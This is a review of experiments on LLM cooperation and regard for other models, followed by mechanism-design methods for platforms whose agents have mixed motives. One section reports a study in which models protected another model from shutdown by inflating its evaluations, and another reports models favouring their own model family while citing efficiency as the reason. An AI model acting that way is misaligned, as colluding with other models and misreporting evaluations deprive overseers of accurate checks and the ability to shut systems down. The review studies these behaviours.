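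*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) told each of six models to maximise its own points. The results show how models behave when given a selfish goal, but not whether they would have one by default.

The models played a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. In single encounters, all the modern models defected almost every time. GPT-4o, an older model, cooperated about half the time in three of the four games.

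Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules. The table shows average payoffs, scaled so that 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. For the last column, they simulated a population in which models with higher payoffs gradually replaced the others.

| Rules | Average payoff | After better earners spread |
|---|---|---|
| Single encounter | 7% | 2% |
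| New partners each round, with records of their past play | 23–32% | Not calculated |
| Repeated encounters with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| A mediator that can play on behalf of those who delegate to it | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts that set payments between players | 80% | 100% |

Self-interest can explain most of this cooperation, and the models usually justified their choices by their own payoffs. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, cooperation changed little when the chance of another round varied between 70% and 90%. This is consistent with self-interest, because with these payoffs cooperation can be an equilibrium whenever the chance is at least 50%. Self-interest explains the games with new partners less well, because the models cooperated more when another round was less likely, although self-interested players would have had less reason to.

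### Do stronger reasoners free-ride more?

Earlier evidence suggested that they do. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Groups of seven agents played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The researchers multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and shared the result equally. Agents could also join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another.

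| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding (5 tokens or fewer) |
|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary models | 13.7 to 18.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 30% |

The reasoning models contributed less than the ordinary ones, but o3-mini's average contribution rose with its reasoning effort.

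Newer models don't clearly fit the pattern. In *CoopEval*, Gemini 3 Flash defected both with and without reasoning. This is weak evidence, because a model that already defects almost every time has no room to become less cooperative. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tests eight models on tasks where agents can help others at no loss to themselves. The stronger o3 achieved only 17% of the best possible result and the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%, but performance across all eight models barely correlated with general capability (r = 0.16). With so few models, this result doesn't rule out a moderate correlation in either direction.

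A model's developer may matter more. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models and found that cooperation in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's models all fell between 69% and 72%, while Google's ranged from 8% to 57%. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt were biased towards cooperation in another repeated prisoner's dilemma.

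These rates still don't show the agents' motives. In the 25-model study, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth, as a self-interested agent might if it expected its partner to retaliate against an earlier defection. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes cooperated after its partner had betrayed it. Self-interest explains that less well, but the cooperation could come from regard for the partner or from a fixed habit.

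### When partners are said to be similar

Two agents that run on the same model may make the same decision for the same reasons. If an agent believes this, it may cooperate without caring about its partner. In the data swap, suppose an agent thinks its partner will make the same choice with probability q and otherwise defect. Its expected payoff is then 3q from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates if q is above 1/3. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because the agent's choice doesn't cause its partner's.

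In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar their partner in a prisoner's dilemma was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Without this information, all the modern models defected almost every time. With it, six models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating once similarity reached 60–80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at 100%. Models that cooperated usually said cooperating was best for their own payoff and rarely mentioned the welfare of both players.

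Some models responded to the similarity score even when the researchers told them that it came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Of the five models in this test, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B seemed to recognise such scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated at a score of 100%. An operator who sees an agent cooperate with partners "like itself" should therefore check whether it cares about them, expects them to make the same choice or is reacting to the label.

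### Apparent concern for other models

Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, looked for consideration between models in realistic work settings. They define welfare regard as a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm others for their own sake, and not because they are useful. They tested GPT-5.5, Kimi K3, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each paired with all five models in turn, in seven settings:

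- As a manager, the model saw a reviewer post hostile comments about its subagent's code. Comforting the subagent or reporting the reviewer counted as regard.
- As a coworker, it could give up places in a queue for shared servers so that another agent could start work. Two further coworker settings involved a software-release pipeline and procurement.
- As a peer, it saw another agent struggling with a mathematical proof. Comfort and offers of help counted.
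- As a researcher, it had to design an experiment that might harm another model, if models can be harmed. Raising concerns, refusing, removing the worrying parts or adding protections counted.
- As a monitor, it could step in when one agent treated another harshly.

Averaged over the settings, Claude showed apparent regard 38% of the time and the other models 27–32%. The ranking depends on which settings go into the average. Grok came second to last overall, but it was the most willing to give up places in the queue and to step in as a monitor. It almost never comforted anyone. Claude was more likely to offer comfort than material help, while GPT was the opposite, so a single regard weight would describe these models poorly. (The researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, or in its fellowship programme.)

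The models' behavior also depended on their role and task. Across Claude, Gemini and GPT, the models comforted a subagent in 43% of cases but a struggling peer in only 14%. Claude was the most protective researcher, giving the subject of an experiment a way to leave 29% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT and 2% for Gemini. Across the three models, they took protective steps in only 3% of cases when an impossible task was meant to measure cheating, but in 43% when the user was just curious to see an agent spiral.

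Claude and Gemini showed more regard for recipients from their own family of models than for others, while Grok showed less. Averaged over the settings, these gaps were as large as 13 percentage points. To find out why, Cassel and colleagues switched the labels in the procurement setting and found a clear effect of the label but not of the actual model. Claude gave resources to GPT-5.5 labeled as Claude Opus 4.8 in 51% of cases, but to Opus 4.8 labeled as GPT-5.5 in only 15%. Claude usually explained its generosity as efficiency and its refusals as a need to focus on its own task, so an operator could not have discovered the bias by reading these explanations.

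Other results look more like a response to what the recipient needs and how much other work helping would leave undone. Claude was far more likely to abandon its own task for a peer that expressed high distress than for one that expressed moderate distress. When Claude acted as a monitor, the number of other conversations that would go unreviewed if it stepped in made a difference in three of six conversations. In those three, it always stepped in when that number was below three, and did so less often as the number rose towards 200. When Claude designed experiments on 66 open models, it also voiced more concern about larger ones.

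Cassel and colleagues caution that a model that seems to care about others may not actually care about them. It might comfort others because people do so in its training data, because it assumes they share its goals or because it avoids anything that resembles distress. It is also uncertain whether models have any welfare and, if they do, what would be good for them. Models wrote that they suspected a test in very few transcripts, but a model may suspect one without writing it down.

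For a worst-case calculation, why a model behaves a certain way matters less than whether it would do so in the situation the guarantee covers. Cassel and colleagues say that nobody has yet shown that concern for others' welfare leads current models to collude. But they cite an experiment by Potter and colleagues (2026) in which all eight models tested acted to protect another model from shutdown, for example by inflating its evaluations. A designer who uses one model to check another should therefore test directly whether the checker is lenient in that task.

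### The case against relying on these tests

The Cooperative AI Foundation doubts that further experiments with games such as the prisoner's dilemma will show how advanced agents would behave in the real world, partly because the games are too simple. But making them more complex makes it harder to distinguish a willingness to cooperate from general reasoning ability. Famous games also appear in training data, so a model may repeat what it has read about them.

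The experiments above support several of the foundation's concerns. In the collective-risk game, adding a selfish goal to otherwise neutral wording cut Claude Haiku's payments at zero risk from about 18 units to almost nothing. Grok and Qwen kept paying when payments could no longer help, which an analyst might have mistaken for generosity. The foundation warns that such cooperation could be falsely reassuring, since it might disappear as models become better strategists. More realistic settings, like those of Cassel and colleagues, may be harder for models to recognise as tests, but it is also harder to calculate what a self-interested agent would do in them.

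The foundation proposes measuring one property at a time in many different tasks, and separately studying how each property affects what happens when agents interact. It distinguishes capabilities, which are things an agent can do, from propensities, which are things it tends to do. Its list has five groups: basic motives, understanding of oneself and others, communication and commitments, behaviour towards norms, and strategic skill. Many of these properties correspond to a quantity or assumption in a worst-case calculation:

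| Property on the foundation's list | Where it enters the calculation |
|---|---|
| Altruism | Regard weights above 0 |
| Spite, or wanting to end up ahead of others | Regard weights below 0 |
| Impartiality | Whether one weight applies to every partner |
| Discounting of future rewards | Whether threats can sustain collusion |
| Credibility and coerciveness | Whether to include threats and commitments |
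| Goal-directedness and consistency | Whether equilibrium describes the agent at all |
| Exploitability | How much others can gain at the agent's expense |

This approach would make it easier to see why an agent cooperated. But Abels and colleagues found that preferences they measured in simple choices didn't carry over to games in which several goals conflicted, which counts against relying on this approach alone. The foundation recognises that its list might leave out or misdescribe important properties, so it still sees a use for simulated dilemmas in checking whether agents with known properties interact as predicted.

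### What a measurement adds to a worst-case argument

One well-run experiment is enough to add a motive to the list of possible motives. For example, if a model reliably favours partners labelled as members of its own model family, a calculation that assumes it gives every partner's interests the same weight is incomplete.

Ruling out a self-interested motive is much harder than finding one. If an agent never harms its partner in ten independent trials, its true rate of harm could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. After 300 trials without harm, the upper limit falls to about 1%. Even if each of 50 agents independently had only a 1% chance of causing harm, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one did. These figures apply only under the conditions tested, and a new prompt, partner or model version could change the rate.

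The precision needed depends on the guarantee. In the checking example from the previous section, a model keeps quiet about another model's fault if its regard weight is above 0.1. The models that Abels and colleagues tested had weights near 0 in games and near 1 in one-off choices, so an operator would trust such a checker if they relied on the games but not if they relied on the one-off choices. To find out whether the checker would report faults, the operator would have to plant known faults, vary the penalty for the model being checked and repeat the test with different labels on that model's work.

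If no regard weight fits the agent, the operator can use the agent's observed behaviour in the calculation instead. For instance, it could work out what happens to a group if one member always skips its last payment. But on an open platform, customers bring their own agents and can change the agents' instructions at any time. The operator can't test all of these agents in advance, so it needs either a guarantee that doesn't depend on their motives, such as a maximin value, or rules that limit what any agent can do.

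## Choosing rules for a population with mixed motives

A designer who can't test every agent still has to choose one set of rules for all of them. Suppose a platform can run its market under rule A or rule B. For each of three possible populations, its designer has worked out the lowest total payoff the agents could end up with:

| | Selfish agents | Partly altruistic agents | Spiteful agents |
|---|---|---|---|
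| Rule A | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| Rule B | 5 | 5 | 4 |

A designer who relies on the self-interest baseline looks only at the first column and picks A. But the baseline is not a lower bound for A, because spiteful agents could reduce the total to 1.

### Maximin and minimax regret

For choices like this, where the decision-maker has no probabilities, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed the maximin criterion in the 1940s, which is to choose the option whose worst result is best. A player finds its maximin strategy with the same calculation, but here the designer applies it to rules and populations. The worst result is 1 under A and 4 under B, so the designer picks B.

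Another statistician, Leonard Savage, suggested looking at regret instead, meaning how far a rule falls short of the best available rule for the population that turns up. This differs from the regret of a learning agent, which compares its actions over many rounds. Rule A falls short by 3 if the agents are spiteful and is otherwise the best choice. Rule B falls short by 1 if they are selfish and by 4 if they are partly altruistic. A designer who wants to minimize the largest possible regret therefore picks A.

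Minimax regret is awkward because adding a rule nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose the designer also considers rule C, which yields 2, 2 and 8. The best result with spiteful agents is now 8, so A's largest regret rises to 7. C's is also 7 and B's is still 4, so the designer switches from A to B.

A more serious problem with maximin is that it makes a decision depend on the worst possibility, however unlikely. The economist John Harsanyi raised this objection in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), using the example of somebody in New York choosing between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Because the plane could crash, someone following maximin would take the dull job. By the same logic, the designer should pick B even if the chance of spite is one in a million.

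Harsanyi recommended assigning probabilities and choosing the option with the highest expected value. If the agents are spiteful with probability p and selfish otherwise, A yields 6 − 5p on average and B yields 5 − p, so B is better once p exceeds 25%. If there is also a 20% chance that they are partly altruistic, p has to exceed 40% for B to be better.

The difficulty is choosing the probabilities. A designer who doesn't know which population is more likely might give each a probability of one third, which favours A by 5.3 to 4.7. But if the designer listed mildly and strongly spiteful agents as separate populations, with the same results for both, each of the four populations would get a quarter and B would win by 4.5 to 4.25, even though the agents were the same.

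The probability of a spiteful population may also depend on the rule, because hostile agents have more reason to join a platform where hostility works. Suppose the population is spiteful with probability 10% under B and 40% under A, and is otherwise selfish. B then yields 4.9 on average and A yields 4. A designer who estimated the 10% from a trial of B and assumed it also held under A would expect 5.5 from A. This dependence seems to be the best reason for using maximin on an open platform. It is absent from Harsanyi's plane example, where the chance of a crash is the same whether or not somebody boards, whereas agents can choose a platform for its weaknesses.

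Maximin does not help, however, if the list of populations includes agents that could destroy everything under either rule, because both rules then have the same worst result. It is often more useful to look for rules under which the agents' motives matter less.

### Rules that stop agents from changing each other's payoffs

An agent's regard for others can affect its choices only if those choices affect others. Take the data swap from the first section, where an agent that defects on a cooperating partner gets 5 and leaves the partner with 0. Suppose the platform checks the data afterwards and makes such a defector pay its partner 3:

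| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| A defects | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, B gets 3 whatever A does. A then values cooperating at 3 + 3α and defecting at 2 + 3α, so A cooperates at every regard weight α.

A designer who assumed self-interest might have set the payment at 2.1, which is enough to stop a selfish agent from defecting. But a defector would then keep 2.9 and leave its partner with 2.1, so an agent with a regard weight α below about −0.11 would still defect. With the extra 0.9, which brings the payment to 3, the designer does not need to know α.

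The payment works only if the platform can detect junk and collect the money, for instance from a deposit. It also works only if B cooperates. If both agents have regard weights below −2, mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because each would rather get 1 than let the other have 2.

In the contracts that Tewolde and colleagues tested with language models, players make similar payments, but only if they agree to them. Tewolde and colleagues prove that, with suitable contracts, rational players can reach in equilibrium any outcome that all of them prefer to some equilibrium of the original game. Spiteful agents may not want to sign, however. Signing the contract above raises both agents' payoffs from 1 to 3, and an agent with a regard weight below −1 would give up its own gain to keep its partner at 1. A platform that needs to cover such agents must make the payment a condition of entry.

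Bierbrauer, Ockenfels and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Mechanism Design and Social Preferences*, define a general condition on mechanisms, the rules that turn agents' reports into outcomes and payments. A mechanism is externality-free if an agent that reports truthfully gets the same payoff whatever the other agent reports. If reporting truthfully is also best for each agent's own payoff, it is an equilibrium even when agents are altruistic, spiteful, envious or vengeful.

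The proof assumes only that agents do what is best for themselves when they can't affect anyone else. Most theories of social preferences satisfy this assumption, but language models may not. In the experiments by Huynh and colleagues, several models kept paying into a shared pool when their payments benefited nobody.

### What robustness to motives costs

Bierbrauer and colleagues tested their condition on people in a trading game. The buyer knows whether they value a good highly or not, the seller knows whether their costs are high or low, and the rules set the quantity and price from what the two report. The rules that would earn the seller most if everybody were selfish leave a high-value buyer almost indifferent between telling the truth and understating their value. If the seller's costs are low, the lie lowers the buyer's payoff by 0.02 and the seller's by 1.13, so a buyer whose regard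 weight for the seller is below about −0.02 would prefer to lie.

Of 63 high-value buyers, 8 lied when the seller's costs were low and 10 when they were high. Under externality-free rules, only 1 and 2 out of 64 did. However, those rules also lower the seller's expected profit:

| Rules | Profit if all buyers are truthful | Profit if all high-value buyers lie |
|---|---|---|
| Best for selfish agents | 4.91 | 4.54 |
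| Externality-free | 4.77 | Lying doesn't lower the seller's payoff |

The externality-free rules give up 0.14 to avoid a possible loss of 0.37, which is worthwhile only if more than 38% of the buyers would lie. About 14% lied in the experiment, so the rules for selfish agents earned slightly more, 4.82 compared with 4.77, though the difference could be due to chance.

A second experiment, on redistribution between a high-skilled and a low-skilled person, had the opposite result. One set of rules, based on work by the economist Thomas Piketty, makes what each person gets depend on both people's reports of their skill, and would produce the highest possible welfare if people were selfish. The alternative is externality-free, as an ordinary income tax is, since each person's tax depends only on their own income. Under Piketty's rules, 17% of high-skilled participants understated their skill,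 about the same share as in the trading game. But here a lie reduced the liar's payoff by 0.02 and the other person's by 1.66. Piketty's rules had an advantage of only 0.08 when everybody was truthful, so the externality-free rules were better once about 5% lied. Average welfare was 6.93 under the externality-free rules and 6.78 under Piketty's.

To choose between the rules, the designer therefore needs to know how many agents will deviate, how much harm each deviation does, and how much they would give up to prevent deviations.

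Bierbrauer and colleagues also found a more profitable solution for the trading game. Only high-value buyers often lied, so the rules just had to keep the seller's payoff independent of the buyer's report. That needn't lower the seller's expected profit if the buyer can pay a different amount from what the seller receives. When value and costs are both low, for example, the buyer pays 3.50 and the seller receives 4.07. When value is high and costs are low, the buyer pays 7.40 and the seller receives 6.99. The platform covers or keeps the difference and breaks even on average. Profit rose to 4.90, significantly more than under either other set of rules. This solution depends on knowing which lies are tempting, and a new type of agent might tell different ones.

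### An auction that removes the reward for spite

A spiteful bidder can hurt its rival in a second-price auction because the losing bid sets the winner's price. *An Externality-Robust Auction* (Bartling and Netzer, 2014) changes the rules so that the winner pays its own bid and every bidder receives a bonus that depends only on its own bid.

With two bidders whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, the bonus for a bid of b is b²/200. If the rival bids its value, a bid of b wins with probability b/100. A bidder with value v therefore expects

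(v − b) × b/100 + b²/200 = vb/100 − b²/200,

which is highest at b = v. A bidder that bids its value gains nothing from winning, since it pays exactly what the item is worth to it. Its whole profit is the bonus, and no rival can change that. If all bidders are selfish, the seller earns the same on average as in a second-price auction.

Bartling and Netzer compared the two auctions in an experiment with 272 people, some of whom bid against a computer and so had nobody to harm. Values and bids were whole numbers from 1 to 100.

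| Auction | Average bid minus value, human rival | Average bid minus value, computer rival |
|---|---|---|
| Second-price | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| With bonuses | −0.4 | 0.1 |

About 3 of the 5 points of overbidding disappeared when there was nobody to harm. This is good evidence that spite caused much of the overbidding, but it can't explain the rest. In both auctions, the bidder with the higher value won about 90% of the time.

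The seller earned 38.0 per auction under second-price rules and 34.0 with bonuses, so a seller has no reason to adopt bonuses as a defence against spite. A platform whose job is to protect bidders from spite would prefer the bonuses. If the bidders held shares in one another, they would tend to underbid in a second-price auction, and the winner would pay less. The seller might then adopt bonuses, but the platform would no longer prefer them.

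The auction with bonuses has drawbacks for bidders too. In a second-price auction, a selfish bidder should bid its value whatever the others do. With bonuses, its best bid depends on how it expects the others to bid, and bids in the experiment were more scattered. The designer also has to know how values are distributed. If the designer set the bonus for values up to 100, but bidders knew that values only went up to 50, they would bid about 59% of their values. Winning would then be profitable again, and a spiteful rival could take that profit away. If high values are rare, the bonuses can exceed the price.

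Both auctions are vulnerable to collusion. In the experiment's version, two colluding bidders could bid 100 and 99, collect about 98 in bonuses and get the item for a net price of 2. In the second-price auction, one of them could bid 1.

### When some agents ignore their incentives

Agents may also have bugs, misread the rules or want to break the system. Eliaz (2002), in *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, calls an agent faulty if it doesn't act on its known preferences, whatever the reason. The designer knows that at most t agents are faulty, but not which ones or what they will do.

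Eliaz requires each non-faulty agent's action to be a best response no matter which agents are faulty or what they do, as long as the other non-faulty agents follow the plan. When no agents can be faulty (t = 0), this is a Nash equilibrium. When all the others may be faulty, each agent needs an action that is best whatever everyone else does.

Truthful bidding in a second-price auction meets this requirement for any number of faulty agents. But a single faulty agent can bid more than the item is worth to anyone and win it even though another agent values it more. Eliaz therefore also requires that the outcome remain one the designer wants even after up to t agents depart from the plan.

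He proves that both requirements can hold in settings where the agents know each other's preferences and the designer doesn't. There must be at least three agents, and t must be below n/2 − 1, so a group of ten can include three faulty agents. In his mechanism, each agent reports everybody's preferences, names an outcome that the designer would want given those preferences, and picks a whole number. With ten agents and up to three faults, the platform then does the following:

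- If at least seven agents agree on the preferences and the outcome, it carries out that outcome.
- If exactly six agree, it still does so, unless the other four all name the same alternative and none of the four would gain from it according to the six agents' report. In that case it carries out the alternative.
- Otherwise, the agent with the highest number chooses the outcome.

Overturning a majority of six takes four dissenters because three could all be faulty. The dissenters must propose an alternative that wouldn't benefit them if the majority were telling the truth, so they have no reason to object to an honest report. The contest over the highest number, which is more useful in a proof than on a real platform, makes it hard for disagreement to be stable because an agent that disliked the result could name a higher number.

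Eliaz's conditions exclude some goals a designer might have. Suppose three agents choose among three options, and the designer accepts any option that at least one agent ranks first. One agent can then disqualify an option by changing its ranking. If one agent may be faulty, this goal fails Eliaz's condition, because a single report shouldn't decide whether an option is acceptable.

A bad equilibrium can also survive if all ten agents give the same false report and each is sure that none of them is faulty, because no agent can then change the outcome alone. Eliaz argues that such equilibria are fragile because they depend on what agents believe about each other's beliefs. This argument is less reassuring for copies of one language model, which could all make the same mistake, so seven matching reports from them may be little better than one.

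Agents that prefer honesty make the problem easier. *Direct Implementation* describes a simpler mechanism that can have several equilibria. If there are at least five agents, all averse to white lies, Eliaz's approach predicts that everyone will tell the truth.

### Selfish and faulty agents in the same system

Byzantine agents may do anything, and protocols that tolerate them usually work only if they make up less than a third or a half of all agents. A designer can't make such protocols safe against self-interest by treating every selfish agent as Byzantine, because all of the agents might be selfish.

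*BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) addresses this with a model named after three kinds of agent: Byzantine, altruistic and rational. Rational agents break the protocol when they benefit from doing so. Altruistic agents, as *Leveraging Altruism in Cooperative Services* explains, follow the protocol, so "altruistic" here means obedient and doesn't imply regard for others. *BAR Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Martin, Aiyer and colleagues) classifies an agent as Byzantine if it deviates for any reason other than its own benefit, so the category would include agents that break the rules to help a partner or out of spite.

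Aiyer and colleagues used this model to build a backup service in which users store data for one another. They describe it as the first such service to tolerate Byzantine users together with any number of rational ones.

A simplified example shows how to combine the two kinds of protection. Suppose an agent's own backup is worth $10 a month to it, and storing other agents' files costs it $2 a month. A rational agent would delete the files if nobody checked. If the platform audits 20% of agents each month and cuts off the backups of those that deleted files, an agent that deletes files loses $2 a month on average, which equals what it saves. A slightly higher audit rate keeps rational agents honest, however many there are. Byzantine agents may delete files anyway. If there could be three of them, the platform stores each file with four agents so that at least one keeps it.

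Audits also affect how many copies the platform needs. At an audit rate of 50%, an agent that deletes files loses 3 more than it saves, so mildly spiteful agents behave like rational ones. At 20%, the same agents might delete files, and the platform would have to count them as Byzantine.

*BAR Games*, by Clement, Napper and colleagues, describes protocols that make rational agents follow the rules and guarantee safety and liveness to all non-Byzantine agents. Safety means the service never does certain wrong things, such as returning a corrupted file, and liveness means it eventually responds.

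The main weakness is the limit on the number of Byzantine agents. Almost all the agents in the Hugging Face incident, for example, were copies of one model. If a single prompt or flaw can make every copy of a model Byzantine, the designer should count those copies together. On a platform with ten agents, six of which run on the same model, three extra copies of each file would not be enough.

### Coalitions and arbitrary behaviour

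Selfish agents might also cheat as a group. In *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (2006), Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern define an equilibrium that allows for this as well as for faults. A combination of strategies is (k,t)-robust if it meets two conditions:

- Nobody in a group of up to k agents can gain when the group deviates together, whatever up to t other agents do.
- No agent that follows its strategy ends up worse off because up to t others behave arbitrarily.

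A Nash equilibrium only has to satisfy the case k = 1 and t = 0.

The two auctions show that the conditions are independent. With second-price rules, bidding truthfully is best for a selfish bidder whatever a faulty rival does. But a faulty rival that bids just below the winner's value takes away almost all the winner's profit, so the second condition fails. With bonuses, a truthful bidder's profit is safe from any number of faulty rivals, but truthful bidding may no longer be best. If a faulty rival always bids 0, a bidder with a value of 50 could bid 1 and gain about 49, while its truthful bid earns a bonus of only about 12.

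In the original data swap, whatever unrandomised strategies the agents choose, either one agent or the pair together could gain by changing strategy. Two defectors would gain by switching to cooperation together, and either of two cooperators would gain by defecting alone. With the compensation payment of 3, neither one agent nor the pair can gain by abandoning mutual cooperation, and an agent that cooperates gets 3 whatever the other does.

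Most systems are harder to repair. A trusted mediator that collects private reports and recommends actions can help, but agents with different operators may not trust anyone in this role. Abraham and colleagues show that the agents can then replace the mediator with messages among themselves if n > 3k + 3t, where n is the number of agents, k is the maximum coalition size and t is the maximum number of faulty agents. Tolerating coalitions of two and one faulty agent requires at least ten agents. If one company runs 50 agents that act together, and there is still one faulty agent, the minimum rises to 154. This minimum doesn't apply if all the agents already trust the platform, because the platform can be the mediator.

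### A procedure for choosing

1. Decide whom the rules protect. In the auction experiment, the rules that kept bidders from harming one another also earned the seller less. If outsiders need protection from the agents, as buyers do from sellers that fix prices, rules that make cooperation more secure are the wrong choice.
2. List the dispositions that tests and entry conditions can't rule out. Count agents with the same model or operator together if they could fail or act together.
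3. If the worry is altruism, spite or favouritism, look for payments or limits that stop agents from changing each other's payoffs. Then compare what this costs with the expected damage from the deviations it prevents. If only one kind of deviation is common, a rule against that one may be enough.
4. If some agents may behave arbitrarily, set an upper limit on their number and check the outcome as well as the incentives. Eliaz's approach suits a designer who needs information that all the agents share. The BAR approach suits a service whose operator can audit selfish agents and keep spare copies for the rest.
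5. If agents can form groups, set k to at least the size of the largest plausible group and look for a joint deviation that pays.
6. For the rules that are left, work out the protected party's worst result in each population. If there is good evidence for the probabilities, choose the rule with the highest expected value. Use maximin if hostile agents could seek out the weaker rule, or if nobody could repair the damage.

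The last point matters more for AI agents than for people. Tomašev and colleagues argue that safeguards must be in place in advance, because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, often too quickly for people to oversee. They also suggest giving agent markets their own currency, partly insulated from the rest of the economy. For a designer protecting people outside the market, this insulation could make the worst result under every rule less harmful, so a less cautious rule might become acceptable.

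## How rules and training built for self-interest change behaviour

A rule may change the dispositions of the agents it governs, although designers usually take these as given when they work out how the rule performs with selfish, altruistic or spiteful agents. The economist Bruno Frey warned that a constitution for knaves may produce knaves, as Bowles (2008) reports in *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"*. If Frey is right, Hume's maxim could help bring about the selfishness it guards against. Economists use the term "crowding out" for cases where an incentive weakens people's other reasons for behaving well.

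### Late parents in Haifa

The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a 20-week study of late pick-ups at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m. At the start of week 5, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who came ten or more minutes late. The other four made no change. At the start of week 17, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation. The table shows the average number of late pick-ups per centre each week.

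| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, fine in force | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 9–16, fine in force | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late pick-ups more than doubled while the fine was in place and stayed high after it ended. One explanation is crowding out. Parents may have first seen the teacher's extra time as a favour they shouldn't abuse, and then, once it had a price, as a service they could buy. This explains the continued lateness only if parents still saw it as a service after the fine ended.

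But purely selfish parents could have behaved the same way. The contract didn't say what would happen to latecomers, so parents may have feared something worse than a fine, such as losing their child's place. A centre that imposes only a small fine shows that it probably won't do anything harsher, and parents remember this after the fine ends. Gneezy and Rustichini could not rule out either explanation. If the parents were purely selfish, they had no goodwill to lose, and an analyst could have predicted the result from self-interest by including the parents' uncertainty about the penalty in the game.

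The evidence since then is mixed. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) again found that a fine increased lateness, which rose further after the fine ended. This time the researchers had data on each family, and lateness increased most among families that had often been late before. The fine therefore didn't work mainly by weakening the most punctual parents' sense of obligation, though those parents may have had less use for the extra time. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the situation to people in an online survey. In their initial results, fines instead reduced how late people expected to be. People may not act as they expect to, so this counts only weakly against the field studies.

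### Distrust and weak penalties

Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d’une sanction*, summarise Frey's argument that a payment or penalty adds one motive but can drive out others, such as a sense of duty or enjoyment of the task, so total motivation may fall. They cite a study by Frey and Oberholzer-Gee suggesting that Swiss citizens were less willing to accept a nuclear waste site nearby when offered compensation.

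Control can have a similar effect. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) reports an experiment in which one person, the agent, chose how much to produce for another, the principal. Producing cost the agent money and benefited the principal, who first decided whether to impose a minimum. A selfish agent would produce nothing without a minimum and exactly the minimum with one, so a principal who assumed self-interest would always impose one. But most agents produced less when the principal imposed a minimum, and most of those agents saw it as a sign of distrust.

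Whether control raises total output depends on how strict it is. Suppose willing workers produce 20 when free, but only 12 (or the minimum, if that is higher) when controlled. Selfish workers produce 0 when free and the minimum when controlled. A minimum of 5 then raises output only if more than 62% of workers are selfish, while a minimum of 15 does so above 25%. The weaker rule does worse because it cuts each willing worker's output by 8 and adds only 5 from each selfish worker.

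Policy designers conventionally assume that the effects of incentives and moral motives simply add up, which Bowles calls separability. He reviews 41 experiments and concludes that this assumption is commonly false. Incentives strengthened moral motives in a few cases but usually weakened them. In one experiment, by Cardenas and colleagues, people in rural Colombia who depended on forests chose how many months to spend harvesting a shared forest. In the first eight rounds, they harvested for about three months less than would have earned them the most individually. Some groups were then allowed to talk to each other, and this gap grew to four months or more. Other groups faced inspections and a fine too small to make full restraint profitable. They showed restraint at first, but in the last three rounds their choices were almost entirely selfish.

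That result shows a loss of goodwill, but not necessarily damage to the forest. Cardenas and colleagues measured restraint by how much less people took than a selfish player would, and the fine had lowered the amount a selfish player would take.

### What crowding out does to the baseline

A guarantee calculated for selfish agents still holds when a rule crowds out the agents' goodwill, even if the rule makes every agent selfish. But the designer loses whatever that goodwill had added above the guarantee.

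In the data swap, two agents with a regard weight of 0.8 cooperate without any penalty, for a total of 6. Suppose the platform makes an agent that defects on a cooperating partner pay that partner 0.5, and this leads both agents to consider only their own payoffs. Defecting on a cooperator still earns 4.5, compared with 3 for cooperating, so both defect and the total falls to 2. The self-interest baseline is also 2 without the payment, so a designer who looks only at the baseline would think the payment harmless.

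The guarantee could fail if agents resent the rule enough to become spiteful. Bowles lists messages of distrust and unfair intent among the reasons incentives backfire. In the version of the data swap with sabotage, a regard weight just below −0.1 is enough to cause serious harm.

A stronger rule avoids both problems in this game. With the payment of 3 from the previous section, agents cooperate with a cooperator whatever their regard weight, so the platform doesn't need the goodwill it might destroy. Bowles argues more generally that self-interest produces efficient results when contracts cover all the ways people harm or benefit each other. Goodwill is valuable because real contracts rarely cover them all.

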